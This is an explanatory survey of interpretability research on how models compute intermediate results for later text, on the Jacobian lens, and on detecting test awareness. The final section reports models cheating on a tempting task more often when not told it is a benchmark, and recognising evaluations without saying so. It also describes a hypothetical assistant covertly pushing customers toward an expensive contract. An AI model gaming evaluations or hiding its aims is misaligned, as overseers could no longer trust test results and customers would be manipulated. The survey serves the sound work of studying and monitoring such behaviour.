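The experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that reads images and text. The image is a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape. The prompt contains the question "What is the letter inside the star?" and ends with "Answer:", so the next token is the letter. The model has to find the panel with the star, then read the letter in it.

The researchers copied states from one run, the source, into another, the target. Each pair of runs used the same four shapes in different orders, with eight different letters. A pair could look like this:

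| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | heart, A | star, B | circle, C | square, E | heart |
| Target | circle, F | square, G | star, H | heart, J | star |

Left alone, the source run gives A and the target run gives H. After a patch, the target's answer shows what the copied state contained:

| Target's new answer | What the copied state contained |
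|---|---|
| H | nothing that affected the answer |
| A | the source's finished answer |
| F | a pointer to panel 1, where the source had its heart |
| J | the request for a heart, which the model then found in the target's image |
| G | the source's arrangement of shapes, which has the star in panel 2 |

In an experiment that scores only one right and one wrong answer, several of these possibilities would look the same.

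Copying the state at the colon, where the model gives its answer, had almost no effect for any layer up to 20. States from layers 23 to 29 transferred the pointer, and states from layer 30 onwards transferred the finished letter. The pointer also appeared earlier in the text, at the shape word in the question, around layers 16 to 20.

Gandikota and colleagues patched all 1,152 attention heads one at a time to find which ones produce the pointer at the shape word. They used different pairs for ranking the heads, choosing how many to keep and testing the result. Replacing the outputs of 16 heads at the shape word, which they call *binding heads*, transferred the pointer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Copying only the queries of the best eight heads transferred the request in 81.0% of cases. Giving another set of eight heads the source's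 image keys transferred the arrangement in 83.1%. The model therefore seems to compute the pointer by matching the requested shape against the image.

Another 16 heads, the *relay heads*, carry the pointer to the colon, eight tokens later. To test this, the researchers changed the pointer at the shape word in one run. In a second, otherwise unedited run, they let only the relay heads read the shape word's values from the changed run. The answer followed the new pointer in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the change at the shape word but gave the relay heads the original values, the original answer came back in 99.8% of cases.

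Blocking the relay heads' attention to the text left only 7.8% of answers intact, compared with 99.8% when random heads were blocked. This test is less specific because it blocks the relay heads' attention to everything in the question, not just the pointer.

Finally, 32 *gaze heads* at the colon use the pointer to attend to the right panel and read its letter. Copying their queries from the source redirected the answer in 74.0% of cases. But the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time when these heads could not attend to the image, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also read the letter. With both routes blocked, it answered correctly only 2.6% of the time.

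The pointer is a good example of computation that serves later text. A question mark follows "star" wherever the star is, so the pointer has no obvious use in predicting the next token. The prompt supplies the question mark, so the model's prediction at "star" goes unused and the pointer can affect the answer only through the cache. Gandikota and colleagues did not measure whether the binding heads also change that unused prediction.

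### Progress that the model works out again at every token

A second task requires several answers. The strip has six panels, and the model must give the letter inside each heart. It writes the letters from left to right, separated by commas, so at each comma it has to keep track of its place in the strip.

The model could represent its progress in at least three ways. To tell them apart, the researchers used a source run that had already given the letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied the state at its last comma into a target run that had written nothing and had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6.

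| If the copied state contains | The target should answer from |
|---|---|
| a count, "two answers done" | panel 3 |
| a set, "panels 2 and 4 done" | panel 1 |
| a position, "done up to panel 4" | panel 6 |

States from layers 13 to 18 acted as a count in 78% to 91% of cases. At layer 20, the target answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so by then the state contained a position, which Gandikota and colleagues call the *cursor*.

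The model derives the cursor from the letter it has just written. Mostly the same binding heads match that letter to its panel in the image. When the researchers let these heads read an image in which the letter was one panel further to the right, the model skipped that panel in 84.2% of cases. When they blocked the comma's attention to the last letter, the model repeated that letter in 67.8% of cases.

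Because the model rebuilds the cursor from the written answers at each step, it can continue from answers it did not generate. When the researchers filled in the third answer and then the first, the model continued with the second in 95.6% of lists.

The model also normally seems to search the image again, even though the cache already holds the result. The shape word contains pointers to all the matching panels, but replacing them changed the next answer in only 21.0% of cases. This rose to 64.5% when the researchers let only the gaze heads attend to the image from the comma, so the model can use the stored pointers.

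This suggests treating progress and aim separately when a model pursues a goal over a long text. The model may have no lasting internal record of its progress. Editing the cursor at one comma changes the next answer, and any further effect comes mainly from the changed text. An aim that doesn't change can stay in the cache. The instruction to list the letters from right to left works this way. Sixteen heads attend to it, and blocking that attention made the model return to left-to-right order in 98.4% of lists.

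The sales assistant's aim of promoting the expensive contract could work like that instruction, with the assistant judging its progress from the conversation so far. But the lists had only four answers, and the instruction was stated in the prompt. The experiments did not test an aim the model had formed for itself. There is some evidence that the mechanism extends beyond the artificial strips. On ordinary photographs, blocking attention to the object just described made the model name it again in 79.6% of cases. Binding, relay and gaze heads also appear in versions of the model with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

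### What can a model compute on a row of dots?

*Filler tokens* are uninformative tokens, such as dots, placed between a question and its answer. In a long row of dots, the next token is nearly always another dot, so anything the model works out there about the question is useful only later.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether a list of digit groups contains three that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, (0, 1), (7, 3) and (3, 6) do. With dots, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them it failed, even after five times as many training steps. One method that would work is to add a different pair of groups at each dot and check whether a third group completes the sum. At the answer position, the model would then only need to check whether there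 was a match at any dot.

The model learned this only when its training mixed rows of dots with written solutions made up of independent sums. Written solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones were not enough. Models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on standard questions.

Dots also can't replace every kind of written reasoning. They give the model more positions to work at but no more layers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a limit for *parity*, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, in an idealised transformer where each head attends to a single position. This transformer can solve parity with a number of written steps proportional to the input's length, but the number of dots it would need grows faster than any fixed power of that length.

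Some current models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models on questions that the models had to answer without written reasoning. The table gives the models' accuracy without and with filler, in per cent.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a number ("the age at which Mozart died plus 93") | 54 → 72 | |
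| The sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A letter in a name the model has to recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| A chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Counting upwards or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled versions of these sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help. A later model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited when it wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

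Filler does not always help. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler improved Qwen3-235B's performance on a counting task, but none did on an arithmetic task. On multiplication, using lists of fruits or animals as filler reduced the model's accuracy from about 91% to almost zero. Some filler evidently changes how a model responds as well as giving it room to compute. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. Accuracy alone can't show whether such gains come from computation on the filler.

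Brauer and colleagues therefore looked inside the models with the logit lens. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number, 74, was readable at the first few dots and the second, 6, at later ones. The sum, 80, appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. The researchers compared only number tokens with one another, so a number could rank first even where the model was about to predict another dot.

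To test whether the answer depends on these states, they replaced the cached keys and values at 100 dots with those from a question about a different fact. On average, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, perhaps because the original question was still in the cache. In the two-fact task, replacing the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler. Replacing the other 41 had little effect.

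This is good evidence that the numbers on the dots influence the answer, though the control over it is much weaker than in the panels task. Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. They gave another language model the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler, but not the question. That model identified the values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. Part of that success came from related words, since keeping only the numbers in the list lowered the rate from 82% to 36% for two-fact sums in DeepSeek V3. The method also misses dark directions because it relies on the logit lens.

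### Chess moves that the network considers in advance

Games also provide known intermediate results, because a puzzle may have only one winning sequence of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as an input position and outputs a probability for every legal move. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

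If the network looks ahead, its present choice should depend on the square it will move to after the opponent's reply. The researchers replaced the network's state for one square at a time with the state from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the future move's square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the present move's square and the square that differed between the two boards, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

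One attention head often carries information from the future move's square to the present move's square. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. A probe could also predict the future move with 92% accuracy, while a probe on an untrained copy of the network predicted the move's landing square with 15% accuracy.

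These results show that the network looks ahead, but not that it computes anything for later use. It chooses one move from the current board and keeps nothing for the next turn. Representing a future move helps it choose the present one, much as anticipating "accountant" helps a language model choose "an".

Later studies of the same network support the finding and qualify it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies a lot between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some middle layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead worked much as it does in solved puzzles, but later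 layers then favoured safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. Steering the network away from safer moves recovered the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. So even when researchers have correctly traced a computation, other parts of the network can override its result.

### A plan that persists between moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a small network that learned the game by trial and error. The network is recurrent, so it can carry a plan from one move to the next and keep revising it without the depth limit of a standard transformer.

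A linear probe predicted the direction in which the network would later push a box from a given square, and was right for at least 90% of these pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the network's state along the probe's vector changed its action as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted success in any of the three alternative directions and excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box. These edits applied to the box's current square, so they mainly tested the plan's effect on the present move. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

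The network also does something similar to using filler tokens. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, and its plan improves faster while it circles than at other times. Giving the network six idle steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar plans in another network of the same design. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with two routes for a box. They edited the network's state to make it plan the long one. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits. However, they repeated part of the edit at every step, so the result doesn't show that the network would have kept the new plan by itself.

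Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tested more directly whether the network relies on a stored plan. They identified 59 *path channels*, each a grid of numbers that marks where a box or the player will move in one or more directions. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cut them back when they meet an obstacle. At each step, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels in the same way reduced the share by 41.3%, while erasing 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network therefore relies on the plan it has carried forward, even though it receives the whole board at every step.

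Some of these channels resemble the second coordinate in the two-number example. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second direction well before the first box moves. After the first box moves, the second direction passes to a short-term channel. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until one dominates. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can store the later push without disturbing the earlier one. Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels, the weights that extend them, and the competition between directions in four more networks they trained separately. They do not report how much changing only a long-term channel affects the next move.

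## Can a readout show what a model may say later?

In the panels, chess puzzles and box-pushing games, researchers knew which intermediate result to look for. For most text, nobody knows this in advance, so a readout that turns any state into a list of words would be useful. The logit lens produces such a list, but it treats every state as if it were about to become the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or *J-lens*, a readout that also counts effects on later tokens.

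### How the lens turns a state into words

The J-lens measures how a small change to a state would change the model's final states, both at the same position and at later ones. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model over a passage. For a state at position t in some layer, calculate how much each number in the final state at position t′ would change if each number in the chosen state rose slightly. The resulting table of slopes is a *Jacobian*. Repeat this for every t′ from t onwards.
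2. Average the Jacobians over all pairs of positions and over many passages. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new state, multiply it by J and apply the usual normalisation and unembedding.

In formulas:

*J = average over passages and positions t′ ≥ t of (change in final state at t′ / change in state at t)*

*J-lens = softmax(unembedding × normalised (J × state))*

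The unembedding has one row for each vocabulary token. Multiplying a token's row by J gives the token's direction in the chosen layer, and a state scores highly for that token if it has a large component along that direction. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged.

In the two-coordinate example, raising the 3 by one raises the later logit of "night" by 0.5 but changes nothing at its own position. The 3 therefore has no effect on the logit lens readout, while a J-lens calculated from that text alone would include the 0.5.

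The passages stay fixed during the calculation, so the J-lens covers effects at the state's own position and through the cache route, but not through the text route. It includes small effects on where later heads attend, which standard attribution graphs leave out. But it combines all positions into one score, so a high score for "night" doesn't show whether the model might say the word next, fifty tokens later or not at all.

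Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many passages to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word when a state points in some direction. A Jacobian from a single passage also reflects how the model uses that state in that particular passage.

The researchers tested the J-lens on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, by a large margin for planned rhymes. The *tuned lens*, which is trained to match the model's next-token prediction, found almost none of the rhymes. This is probably because the researchers applied it at a line break, where the next token carries little information about the rhyme. In most layers, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

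### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the readout's top word was "orange" in several layers. It switched to "edly", the next token, only in the last few layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same fragment, followed by "seven" in higher layers.

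The sentence determines the next token here, so the fruit probably has little effect on that token. But the researchers did not remove "orange" to check, and nothing later in the text required it, so the fruit could belong in the "never used" row of the earlier table. The result is also weak evidence that the model was deliberately holding the fruit in mind, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt made it readable almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

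Another test comes closer to showing that a model prepares a later answer. In seven prompts, the user asked the model to think of an item from some category but not to reveal it yet. While the model was reading the request, the item it eventually named was already at or near the top of the readout. This was usually not true of the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The readout alone doesn't show that the model used this earlier choice, because it could choose the same favourite item again when it has to answer.

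Readable concepts appear about 38% of the way up Sonnet's layers and give way to next-token predictions at about 92%. Within this band, the same word often stays at the top of the readout across neighbouring positions. The band extends into the upper half of the layers, where Csordás and colleagues found little that later positions in Llama 3.1 70B relied on. Both findings can be right, because a concept in a high layer may be used only at its own position. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", for example, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout one after another in the upper layers of Claude Opus 4.5, all at the last token of the prompt.

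### Which swaps change later text?

Gurnee and colleagues swap one word that can be read from the model's state for another, to test whether the model uses the first. They measure how much of the state lies along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

This works well for reasoning within a single prediction. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping in a randomly chosen replacement produced the answer matching that replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

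The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8". To test this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and found that these swaps took effect about 17% of the model's depth higher than the animal swaps. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. But the number is the next token, so these experiments show hidden intermediate steps rather than delayed use.

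In the rhyme experiment, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the readout already contained "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the readout changed the ending to "morning light". The planned rhyme therefore affected the word before it, which Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a change to the whole line, but only the last two words change in the published example.

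The swap also covered every position, including the one where the model chose "coming", so the example doesn't show that a state at the line break caused the change through the cache. A separate test of rhymes came closer to showing this. The researchers removed the planned word's direction everywhere except at the position whose prediction they measured, so any effect had to come from other positions.

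The clearest later effect comes from an experiment on injected "thoughts". In the user's message, the researchers told the model that someone may have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout that message, but not in the answer. They also wrote the start of the answer, in which the model says that it has detected something. The model usually named the injected word when it came to identify the thought, and the injection did not make it say the word earlier in its answer.

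Only the cache could have carried "lightning" from the message to the answer, and the words in between did not reveal it. This is good evidence that a state can stay in the cache until a particular question makes it relevant. Like other insertion experiments, though, it does not show how often the model stores something similar without an insertion.

The researchers also identified the attention heads that copy J-lens directions between positions most strongly and faithfully. These heads are mostly in the first half of the band where concepts are readable. Disabling the top 1% cut the rate at which the model reported injected words from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

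In ordinary text, disabling the same heads removed a third of the readout's top 25 words in the most affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Much of the information these heads carry therefore seems to matter little for predicting the next token. The experiment did not test how much of it matters for later text.

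### How much of the average comes from later positions?

In a 128-token passage, fewer than 2% of the pairs in the average combine a position with itself, and the rest combine a position with a later one. But the slopes for these later-position pairs may be tiny, so the average could still mostly reflect effects on the next token.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-8B. For each pair of positions, they calculated the *energy*, the squared size of the pair's Jacobian. A small share of pairs held most of the energy. Some of these pairs combined a position with itself or a close neighbour, especially in later layers. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The researchers therefore describe the lens as a mixture of short-range prediction and a few important concepts.

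They then built versions of the lens from different sets of pairs and compared them on the six kinds of task that Gurnee and colleagues had used. The first column of numbers in the table shows the average number of consecutive final layers whose top word was already the next token. The other two show the average number of combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words.

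| Pairs included | Layers predicting the next token | Places showing the concept, all tasks | Places showing the concept, poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 | 18.8 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 | 21.1 |

A lens built only from same-position effects revealed nearly as many concepts as the full lens, even in poetry. So a planned rhyme in the readout is not evidence that the state affects later positions, because a lens that ignores those positions would usually have shown it too. The version without same-position effects also worked fairly well, so the directions that make a model say a word now seem to overlap a good deal with those that make it say the word later. That overlap makes the lens useful for finding concepts, but it also means a readout can't separate the next-token effect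 from the later effect.

However, energy is an imperfect measure of importance. The residual stream carries every part of a state up to the final layer at the same position, so same-position slopes are large even for information that the model never uses. A rhyme might affect a later word through a single direction, which would contribute very little energy. Yan and colleagues do not convert their results into a typical distance in tokens, and describe the work as in progress.

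They also explain what the average means mathematically. If states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average slope would be the same as the slope of the best linear prediction:

*J = covariance of later final states with the state × inverse covariance of the state*

The J-lens would then resemble a look-ahead probe trained to predict later final states. But real states are not Gaussian and the model is not linear. The errors from both assumptions grow with distance from the output, which may be why readouts from early layers make little sense. The derivation also treats later final states as if they depended on one state alone, when they also depend on the states at other positions. A probe can use correlations with those other states, whereas a Jacobian holds them fixed. J-lens readouts are therefore less likely than a probe's to reflect text that the state predicts but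 does not influence.

### It failed on GPT-2 but worked on Qwen

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In his review, which appeared in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he describes replicating some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He and two students built a J-lens for it from only 25 passages and found broadly similar behaviour.

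Nanda illustrates the value of later positions with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models tend to look up facts about Jordan at the word "Jordan", before the text shows which fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so the logit lens may miss it there, but it may well come a few words later. Nanda interprets Anthropic's comparisons of different versions of the lens as showing that later positions account for most of its advantage over the logit lens. But Gurnee and colleagues say the versions perform fairly similarly, and the Qwen3-8B results also suggest that later positions matter less than Nanda's interpretation implies.

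Nanda found the swaps more convincing than the readouts. He was impressed by a prompt that requires the model to repeat or change its previous choice, depending on whether the last outcome made it happy. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the readout already contained words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping the directions for these words reversed the later choice. Nanda sees no reason why a model would need that decision to predict what follows a full stop. But he also found prompts in the Qwen replication where swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well. In those cases, swapping the concept may have inserted part of the answer directly.

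An independent replication on GPT-2 failed. It compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens predicted real text. The J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on the next five tokens. In GPT-2 small, its score was 8 to 9 nats lower for each token, meaning it gave the right token a probability thousands of times smaller. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. Using more passages to build the lens did not help. Leaving out the first tokens of each passage improved the results in early layers, but the J-lens still did worse everywhere.

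Part of this failure is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens. They were looking for unspoken concepts rather than upcoming words, and the GPT-2 replication did not repeat that test. GPT-2 is also very small, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. Still, the result for the next five tokens is a good reason not to treat the J-lens as a forecast. Most upcoming tokens are words like "the" and "of", and a state can influence whether the model later says "basketball" without containing information about the words in between.

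### Reading the memory of a Mamba model

A J-lens readout covers the state at one position, but a transformer can also use everything in its cache. When Sonnet read a long list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma showed only about six of the words read so far, across all layers in the band. The others had dropped out, but their keys and values were still in the cache.

*Mamba* models have no attention and no cache. Each layer carries information forward in a memory of fixed size, the *recurrent state*, and updates it at every token:

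*new memory = A × old memory + B × new input*

A and B control how much old information the layer keeps and how much new information it adds. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) built one J-lens for this memory and another for the residual stream. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked known intermediate concepts, where a score of 1 means the concept always came first.

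In Mamba-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the memory lens did better than the residual lens on all six kinds of task. On arithmetic with several operations, for example, the memory lens scored 0.80 and the residual lens scored 0.46. Combining the two usually worked better still. In tests with long lists, earlier words remained readable in the memory while their visibility in the residual stream changed. However, the memory lens scored only 0.10 on planned rhymes in poetry, and a control with scrambled memory scored about half that.

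The memory lens was more reliable at finding concepts than its directions were at controlling the answer. Suppose a question asks for the language of a country that it describes but does not name. If researchers replace "Brazil" with "Mexico" in the model's internal state, the answer should change from "Portuguese" to "Spanish". Wang and Reid developed an edit that was good at making models say a chosen word, but on questions like this it often made them say the inserted concept, here "Mexico". A direction can therefore make a model say a word without being the representation the model uses to reason from that concept.

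### Concepts longer than a token

Each J-lens direction stands for one token, so the lens can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A model has to think of a black hole to answer "event horizon", but the J-lens on Llama 3.1 8B shows only "black", ranked eighth.

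Their *Concept Lens* uses such fragments as clues. It gives the model the original prompt and a fragment, and has it complete the concept. It then has the model read each candidate in a separate, neutral text, derives a direction from the resulting states, and measures how well that direction matches the state being studied. Gong and colleagues tested five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts. On average, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with clues from the J-lens and 54.5% with clues from the *R-lens*, a related readout.

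The *template lens*, an earlier method by Gurnee and colleagues, reached 21.7%. It builds a direction for each phrase from passages where that phrase comes next, so it may favour words that come next over later ones.

The main difficulty for Concept Lens is proposing the right candidate. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten for at least 80% of prompts in every model. But the proposals come partly from the prompt, and a model that sees the prompt and "black" can often infer "black hole" without using the state, so only the matching step tests whether the state contains the concept. Gong and colleagues also swapped the derived directions, and the answers shifted towards those for the new concepts.

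A readout can show more abstract concepts if the model's vocabulary has longer tokens. Qwen has single Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". In Nanda's replication, these tokens appeared after an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line", and "song" or "poem" appeared next. Steering against the Chinese tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading, although steering can also damage a model in other ways. English-language models may have similar concepts that the J-lens can't show because no single token expresses them.

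### Averaging and unsayable states

Averaging over many texts shrinks the measured effect of uses that are peculiar to one text. In the two-coordinate example, the slope from the second coordinate to "night" was 0.5. If heads read that coordinate for only one pair of positions in a hundred, the average slope would be 0.005. The coordinate might never appear near the top of the readout, even in the text where it determines the rhyme. A Jacobian calculated for that text alone would show the effect, but would not give a general dictionary of directions.

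Some information guides a model's writing without appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. Sonnet broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When they instead asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Both results held across eleven passages.

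A concept can also be readable without affecting what the model writes. In eight experiments with passages in different languages, the readout showed the language's name whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. For a Spanish passage, swapping the concept "Spanish" for "French" made the model answer "French" when asked for the language, and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

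The readable directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's states. The rest includes much of what the model needs for grammar, layout and other routine work, and some of that clearly affects later text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could also miss a harmful behaviour if training had made it automatic. The sales assistant might keep steering customers towards the expensive contract without "contract" or "persuade" appearing in the readout.

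## Can these methods find goals and beliefs about the situation?

A planned rhyme is relatively easy to study because researchers know roughly which word to look for and where the model will write it. They know neither for a goal or a belief about the situation. The sales assistant's aim, for example, doesn't correspond to any one word, might matter after ten tokens or ten thousand, and may have only small effects spread over a whole conversation. Researchers also have no record of what a model believed at a given moment, so they can't easily check whether a readout is right.

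The best-studied case is a model's belief that somebody is testing it. Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the results mean little if the model behaves differently in ordinary use. As with rhymes, researchers need to know whether they can decode the belief, whether changing it changes later behaviour, and how much changing it affects the next token. Most research so far has been on decoding, with some on later behaviour and almost none on the next token.

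### Noticing a test without mentioning it

Developers usually measure test awareness by having another language model search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses any awareness that the model does not write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

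AISI's later *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news article about it, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it then acted differently. The article also reports that recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

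Donnelly and colleagues call a model's recognition of a test *unverbalised* if it does not lead the model to write that it is being tested. Such recognition can still have a large effect on the next token, since a model that suspects a test might choose more careful words from the start of its answer without saying why. The agent that lists files as usual and only later leaves the password folder closed is a narrower case, and a method that detects unverbalised recognition in general may not detect it.

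Being told about a test can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these results very tentative. They also don't show that the model stored a belief, because it could reread the line at any point.

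For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for such beliefs inside the model. Another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored whether the readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice. The judge found a connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge can find a convincing connection between a readout and a choice even if the model would have made the same choice anyway, so measuring the effect requires changing the internal state itself.

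### Steering a model away from the belief

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained probes on passages where models wrote about being tested, then used the probes' directions as steering vectors. The table lists how often the models' reasoning showed test awareness on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

| Model | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
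|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 13.0% | 64.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 0% | 7.1% | 19.1% |

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models, including base models without any assistant training. The size of the effect varied between models, and strong steering could make them produce nonsense or nothing.

These results show that the directions affect what models write about tests. They are weaker evidence of a stored belief, because steering usually acts at every token and so can promote words like "test" just as the model is about to write them, much as Jacopin's injected features promoted a rhyme at the end of the line.

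Effects on other behaviour are more informative. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Salem's steering also changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along the difference between test prompts and deployment prompts. This changed the results of three separate tasks, while random vectors changed none of them. The steering also made the model slightly less accurate in general.

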